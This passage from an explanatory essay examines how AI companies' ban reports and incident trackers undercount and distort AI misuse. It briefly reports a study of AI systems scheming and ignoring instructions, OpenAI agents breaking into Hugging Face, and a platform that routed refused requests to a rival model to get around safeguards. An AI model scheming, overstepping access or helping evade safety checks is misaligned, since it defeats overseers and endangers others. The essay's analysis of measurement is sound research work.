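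That is a large change for one year, so attackers' behaviour probably did change somewhat. Guru and colleagues point to more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into. But the techniques changed much less than the scores. The typical account used 16 techniques in both periods, and the use of account discovery, a way of exploring a network after a break-in, rose by only 8.9%. If many accounts score just below the threshold for medium risk, a small rise in scores can move many of them across it. The scores are also partly based on Anthropic's classifiers and threat intelligence, so the same user might score higher once the company knows more about them.

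Guru and colleagues also write that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing. The rise from 33.5% to 56.1% can't support this, because a share can rise while the number falls. If Anthropic had documented 500 accounts in the first period and 250 in the second, the number of riskier accounts would have fallen from about 168 to 140.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 accounts it examined, or 67.3%, used AI for tasks such as writing malware to prepare an attack. It also states that the 832 are only a subset of the accounts Anthropic banned. Blockchain.News nevertheless applied the figure to banned accounts in general in its headline, *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic*.

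This headline applies the 67% to every account Anthropic banned, but the study covered only a selected set of cyber cases. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and 67% of those would be about 970,000, whereas the study found 560 over a whole year. The headline also gets the numerator wrong, because the 67% refers to malware. All 832 accounts in the study had a link to malicious cyber activity, so if that counts as using AI for cyberattacks, the figure for this set should be 100%.

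### Misuse that no company sees

Even perfect detectors at every AI company would miss people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant worked with the country's intelligence service. The case appears in a report on disrupted operations, but Anthropic's ban only ended the consultant's access to Claude. The finished system ran on local models, so the surveillance could continue.

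Operators can also split their work across different companies' models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another provider's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model to edit photographs. A company that saw only the edited photographs would have had little reason to suspect fraud. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the return of a Russian group that OpenAI had exposed in 2024. The group used other companies' tools to make videos. If every company involved bans such a group, it appears several times in their combined totals.

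Better safeguards at one company may just move misuse to another. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude, including some whose work could make viruses more dangerous. The platform's developers had it send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and their software test failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic would therefore block fewer dangerous requests even if researchers made just as many.

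Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator returned within days. OpenAI acknowledges, in its account of how it fights child exploitation, that some people it has banned also try to return with new accounts. A ban count therefore includes some people more than once, while those who move permanently to a downloaded model no longer appear in it.

Some misuse is invisible even though it happens on a company's own models:

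- The research platform reached Claude partly through a service with zero data retention, an arrangement that leaves Anthropic without stored conversations to review.
- Other users steal API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. One hacktivist attacked European political groups for a month entirely with stolen keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Anthropic's records attribute such activity to the customer until someone notices the theft.
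- Safeguards may not be running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's classifiers for biological and chemical weapons didn't cover its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Serious misuse among them may well have been rare, but those classifiers would have flagged nothing either way.

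### Why companies leave out details

Some omissions protect people. In its biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions, countries and particular biological agents. The Next Web notes that the people involved were working scientists and that Anthropic didn't claim they meant any harm. Two of the cases involved research with an openly medical purpose, so naming the scientists could have harmed innocent people. Guru and colleagues also anonymised their data so that readers couldn't identify the users.

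Other details could help misusers. Anthropic sensibly printed only a small sample of the techniques that rival laboratories used to extract Claude's reasoning, but this means outsiders can't check some of its claims. OpenAI likewise didn't name the outlets that ran the fake Iranian journalists' work, so readers can't look up the articles or search for ones that OpenAI missed.

None of these reasons justifies leaving out the number of active accounts. That number may be commercially sensitive, but publishing it would not identify anyone or help anyone evade a classifier.

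### Figures that would make the reports usable

A few additions would turn a ban total into an estimate of misuse on a company's own service:

- The number of accounts active in the same period, excluding those the company blocked before their first message.
- Bans by every rule the user broke and by how the company found the case, with the dates of any changes to rules or detectors.
- The share of a random sample of bans that reviewers confirm as correct.
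- The share of misusers that the company catches, measured with a random sample of accounts or with planted cases.
- A rough number of operators behind the accounts, and the typical time between an operator's first misuse and the ban.

With the first four, a reader could calculate:

misusing accounts = bans for harmful use × share confirmed / share caught

Suppose a company with 200 million active accounts bans 1 million for harmful use, reviewers confirm 90% of a random sample of those bans, and the company catches about 20% of misusers. The estimated number of misusing accounts is 1,000,000 × 0.90 / 0.20, or 4.5 million, which is 2.25% of all active accounts. If the share caught could be from 13% to 29%, as in the earlier example of a random check, the range is 3.1 million to 6.9 million accounts, or about 1.6% to 3.5%. The last item on the list would then help convert accounts into people.

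## What AI incident trackers allow a reader to infer

Incident trackers draw mostly on the news, so they can include cases that no AI company could match to an account. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a case from May 2026 in which scammers reportedly cloned the voice of a Bay Area woman's daughter to convince the woman that her daughter had been kidnapped. The company whose software made the clone may never learn of the scam. Booth (2026) reports in TIME's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that more than a third of incidents recorded since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer.

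### How the trackers choose and merge cases

The researcher Sean McGregor began building the AI Incident Database (AIID) in 2018. It relies on people to send in articles, and most contributors do so when they happen to read one. Human editors decide which articles describe harm or near harm involving AI, and group reports of the same event into one entry. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. The database had reached 1,618 entries by the end of July 2026.

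The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a tracker that depends on software instead. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. Language models sort the events that involve AI into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and unrelated news.
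3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them decides the label for the event.
4. Software finds the ten existing entries most similar to the new one, and a language model decides whether to merge it with any of them.

In mid-September 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many entries as the AIID. Because the total includes hazards, it doesn't show that the monitor had found ten times as much harm. Of the 16 newest entries on its front page, eight were hazards, and six of those were warnings, proposals, plans or debates, such as a bank chief's warning about job losses and an argument over whether AI threatens Bitcoin.

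MIT runs a third well-known tracker, which doesn't collect its own cases but uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and classify each incident by type of harm and severity. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also charts AIID entries, and the insurance researchers' incident index used them as one of its four series. The same rise in the AIID, the MIT tracker and the Our World in Data chart is therefore a single piece of evidence.

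### Six filters and an eightfold rise

Booth reports that incidents involving malicious actors, particularly scammers and people spreading disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022, based on MIT's classification of AIID entries. Malicious use probably grew a great deal, since ChatGPT only came out in late 2022 and deepfakes have become much better and easier to make. But Atherton, who edits the AIID, told Booth that the overall rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

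Mengesha and colleagues, who include McGregor and one of the MIT tracker's developers, describe six filters that a case has to pass before a tracker lists it. If each filter lets through half of the cases that reach it, 6,400 cases become 100 entries:

| Filter | What has to happen | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable, and someone notices it | 3,200 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI's part in it | 1,600 |
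| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 800 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 400 |
| Capture | The tracker picks up the report | 200 |
| Scope | The case fits the tracker's definition | 100 |

The tracker lists (1/2)⁶ of the cases, or 1 in 64. These pass rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A change in one filter can create a trend in the number of entries even when the amount of misuse is constant. Suppose there are 6,400 cases every year and each of the six filters passes 50% of the cases that reach it, leaving 100 entries. If police and reporters start asking victims whether AI was involved, and attribution improves from 50% to 90%, the number of entries rises to 180. Smaller improvements at every stage have a larger combined effect because the pass rates multiply. If all six rose from 50% to 71%, the number of entries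 would grow about eightfold.

Selective reporting can also hide growth in misuse. If the number of cases doubled from 200 to 400, but reporters lost interest in routine deepfake scams and the share of cases made public fell from 50% to 25%, the tracker would still list 100.

Which incidents a tracker records can depend on what one editor decides to look up. The AIID added 148 entries between May and July 2026, while its roundups from November 2025 and February 2026, which also covered three months each, had 101 and 108. Atherton, an AIID editor, warns against reading the clusters in the latest batch as a measure of how often harm occurred. After noticing reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election, he worked backwards through local coverage to find earlier cases. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence, so his search more than doubled the size of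 that group.

Late additions distort the trend in the other direction. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and an earthquake-warning failure from 2023. Because editors keep adding old cases, the count for the most recent year tends to look too low compared with earlier years. Considering only this effect, the eightfold rise could be an underestimate.

The OECD also notes on its front page that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Dividing by AI news helps correct for growing media interest in AI, but the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on the OECD monitor, has a similar limitation. It sorts the coverage into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share, so a surge in one theme lowers the shares of the others even if their counts stay the same.

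### Which harms get listed

The mix of harms in a tracker is a poor guide to the mix of actual cases, because pass rates differ so much between types of harm. A case with a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters has a 53% chance of being listed, while a case with a 20% chance at each filter has about a 1 in 15,600 chance.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, trackers are most likely to list sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related harm to vocal, English-speaking people with resources. A fatal driverless-car crash is an example. Trackers are least likely to list slow, diffuse harm in places that get little press attention. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country might penalise people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone having named the pattern.

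Different filters tend to keep different kinds of misuse out of a tracker. A celebrity deepfake that promotes an investment is public, so it has a good chance of being listed, whereas a phishing email is usually excluded at the attribution filter. A case involving a fake nude of a pupil may appear only in the school's records, since the family and the school both have reasons to keep it private. Failed attempts rarely get past the first filter.

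### Three million images, one entry

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1329* covers the estimated 3 million sexualised images generated by Grok in one entry, with 29 news reports and official statements attached. Its policy is to group "variants", which share the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first reported incident. An AI system that skipped and misannounced graduates' names at an Arizona college also has one entry.

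This is a sensible way to organise an archive, and the AIID doesn't present an entry as a measure of size. But it means a count of entries gives equal weight to events that differ in scale by a factor of a million.

The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, with at least ten entries on Grok's sexualised images in January 2026 alone. *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) both give a figure of 3 million images. *EU Criticizes and Restricts Grok AI for Generating Sexualized Images* (2026) and *EU Investigates Grok AI for Generating Illegal Deepfake Child Sexual Abuse Content* (2026), both dated 5 January, cover the European response.

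The likely cause is that the monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for a month can therefore produce more entries than an equally harmful one that fades in three days. The monitor can also merge unrelated events. One entry from September 2026 combines the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with a copyright lawsuit.

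Classification also makes misuse harder to count. The machine-assigned MIT labels put Incident 1329 under "Exposure to toxic content", with AI as the main cause, instead of under malicious actors and misuse. The labels are defensible because Grok made the images, but users asked for them, so a count of malicious use based on these labels would leave out one of the largest measured episodes of AI misuse.

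Mengesha and colleagues show how much duplicates can matter in a case study of chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it. (This is a failure of the models, not misuse.) They searched the OECD monitor for American cases and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

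They also estimated the number of such conversations independently of the trackers, mostly from OpenAI's published figures. That number rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from 4 million to 12 million. So the matching entries rose nearly tenfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose only 1.7-fold and the estimated rate per conversation fell by almost half.

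The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations to all such conversations, and to every other company's chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per conversation fell. Still, the example shows how much a raw count can differ from any plausible trend in the harm.

The same method did not work well for misuse. It could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported.

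### What the compilers concede

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) compile 487 records of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents. They state that none of their counts estimates how often such events happen, how risky a vendor is or how well a safeguard works.

In one check of 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm to someone. But a single security research website supplied 75 of those records, mostly demonstrations that harmed nobody. The share depends heavily on who publishes the reports. Leaving that site out raises it to 31%, and leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

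The registry began with 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, and 115 of those records were duplicates. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the duplicates for a capture-recapture estimate of how many events were never disclosed, because the sources overlap and nobody sampled them at random. An estimate from the overlap between the AIID and the OECD monitor would have a similar problem. Both depend on the news, so a case that no journalist covered is likely to be missing from both.

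*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) tried to avoid relying on news coverage by searching posts on X. It looked for scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers don't share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. The paper studies how models behave rather than how people misuse them, but anyone counting misuse from public posts would face the same problems.

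Researchers collected 3.4 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026 and used language models to narrow them down to 698 separate incidents with credible evidence. The number of incidents per month rose 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319. To check whether people were simply posting more, the researchers compared this increase with the growth in all posts that seemed to report scheming, which rose only 1.7-fold.

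That comparison makes it unlikely that a general rise in posting explains the whole increase. Several popular AI agents came out during those months, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that greater use of agents could have contributed, as could people getting better at posting convincing screenshots. They are almost certain that the true rate is higher than their data suggest, but say that "by how much is impossible to determine" without AI developers' internal monitoring data.

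They also found that the AIID had captured only a small fraction of their incidents. That is useful evidence of what the news misses, though many of the incidents were too minor for a newspaper to cover.

### What trackers are good for

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, defends trackers as a way for companies to learn from one another's mistakes. He started the AI Incident Database (AIID) because companies kept repeating those mistakes and had no shared record of them. A case can be valuable for that purpose even if nobody knows how common such cases are.

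Incident trackers include two cases from Florida, in January and April 2026, in which scammers reportedly sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated images of their pets and asked for money for vet bills. These cases show that the scam exists, how it works and whom it targets, which is enough for an animal shelter to warn people about it, but they can't show how often it happens.

An entry can also record what happened after the harm. The reports attached to Incident 1329 describe X restricting the image tool to paying users, Indonesia and Malaysia blocking Grok, and British and Californian authorities opening investigations. The Washington Post then found that the separate Grok app still produced undressed images of women after X had limited the tool on its own site. A regulator checking a company's promised fix could learn more from this sequence of events than from a yearly total of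 incidents.

Readers can also use trackers to set a minimum number of incidents. If ten listed deaths are distinct and well documented, there were at least ten. For most misuse, though, the minimum is probably too far below the true number to be of much use. Setting a minimum also requires removing duplicates and checking the allegations, since many AIID titles contain words such as "reportedly" or "purportedly".

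The AIID may be the best-known record of AI harms, but Atherton's own warnings are good reasons not to treat it as a measure of them. McGregor goes too far in calling it "the world's standard measure of AI harms".

### Mandatory and confidential reporting

McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would contribute reports of their own incidents, but eight years later most still don't. A company that writes an honest account of how its product hurt someone may have to hand that account to the opposing lawyers if it is sued. He recommends that companies let their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that they can improve their products without adding to their legal risk.

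Aviation gets around this reluctance in two ways. American aircraft operators must report accidents to a federal safety board, and airliner crashes are hard to hide. Pilots and air traffic controllers can also report mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. These reports reveal many events that nobody else would have known about. But Kumar and colleagues note that NASA says its voluntary reports can't be used to estimate the total frequency of such events or a stable trend.

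Confidential reporting works in aviation because most pilots who report made an honest mistake and want others to avoid it. A fraudster has no such motive, so the people who might report AI misuse in confidence are bystanders such as bank staff, teachers and employees of AI companies, and they see only some of the cases.

Medical researchers have measured how much voluntary reporting misses. Britain's Yellow Card scheme and similar schemes elsewhere let doctors and patients report suspected side effects of drugs. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir compared such reports with more thorough counts in 37 studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

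At the median under-reporting rate, there are about 17 real side effects for each one reported. At a rate of 82% there are about 6, and at 98% there are 50. So even in a field that has studied its own under-reporting for decades, no standard multiplier can convert reports into a total. Drug regulators can also use prescription and sales data to estimate how many people took a drug, whereas AI trackers rarely have a comparable denominator.

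### Whether AI reporting duties cover misuse

The AI-specific reporting duties now in force in the EU and the United States cover misuse only when its consequences are very serious.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. The Act's separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, was due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems.

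Misuse can count as a serious incident if, for example, it leads to a death or serious property damage. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the definition excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The Act also doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports.

California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026 and applies to only a few developers. They must report catastrophic harm, certain security breaches and loss of control over a model. Misuse could qualify if, for example, a model helped someone build a weapon that killed more than 50 people, but ordinary scams, fake nudes and propaganda campaigns would not. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027.

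The older American duty to report child sexual exploitation, which produces the CyberTipline's figures, covers far more everyday misuse than either state law. But it isn't specific to AI, and it covers only one kind of harm.

In June 2026, members of Congress introduced H.R. 9333, a bill that would define terms including "misuse" and "safety incident" and open a path to federal reporting. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, because governments already have systems for collecting those reports and companies object less to making them. That may well be the most practical order, but a government database built that way would include AI-assisted hacking long before fake nudes of schoolchildren, so nobody could use its early totals to compare how common the two are.
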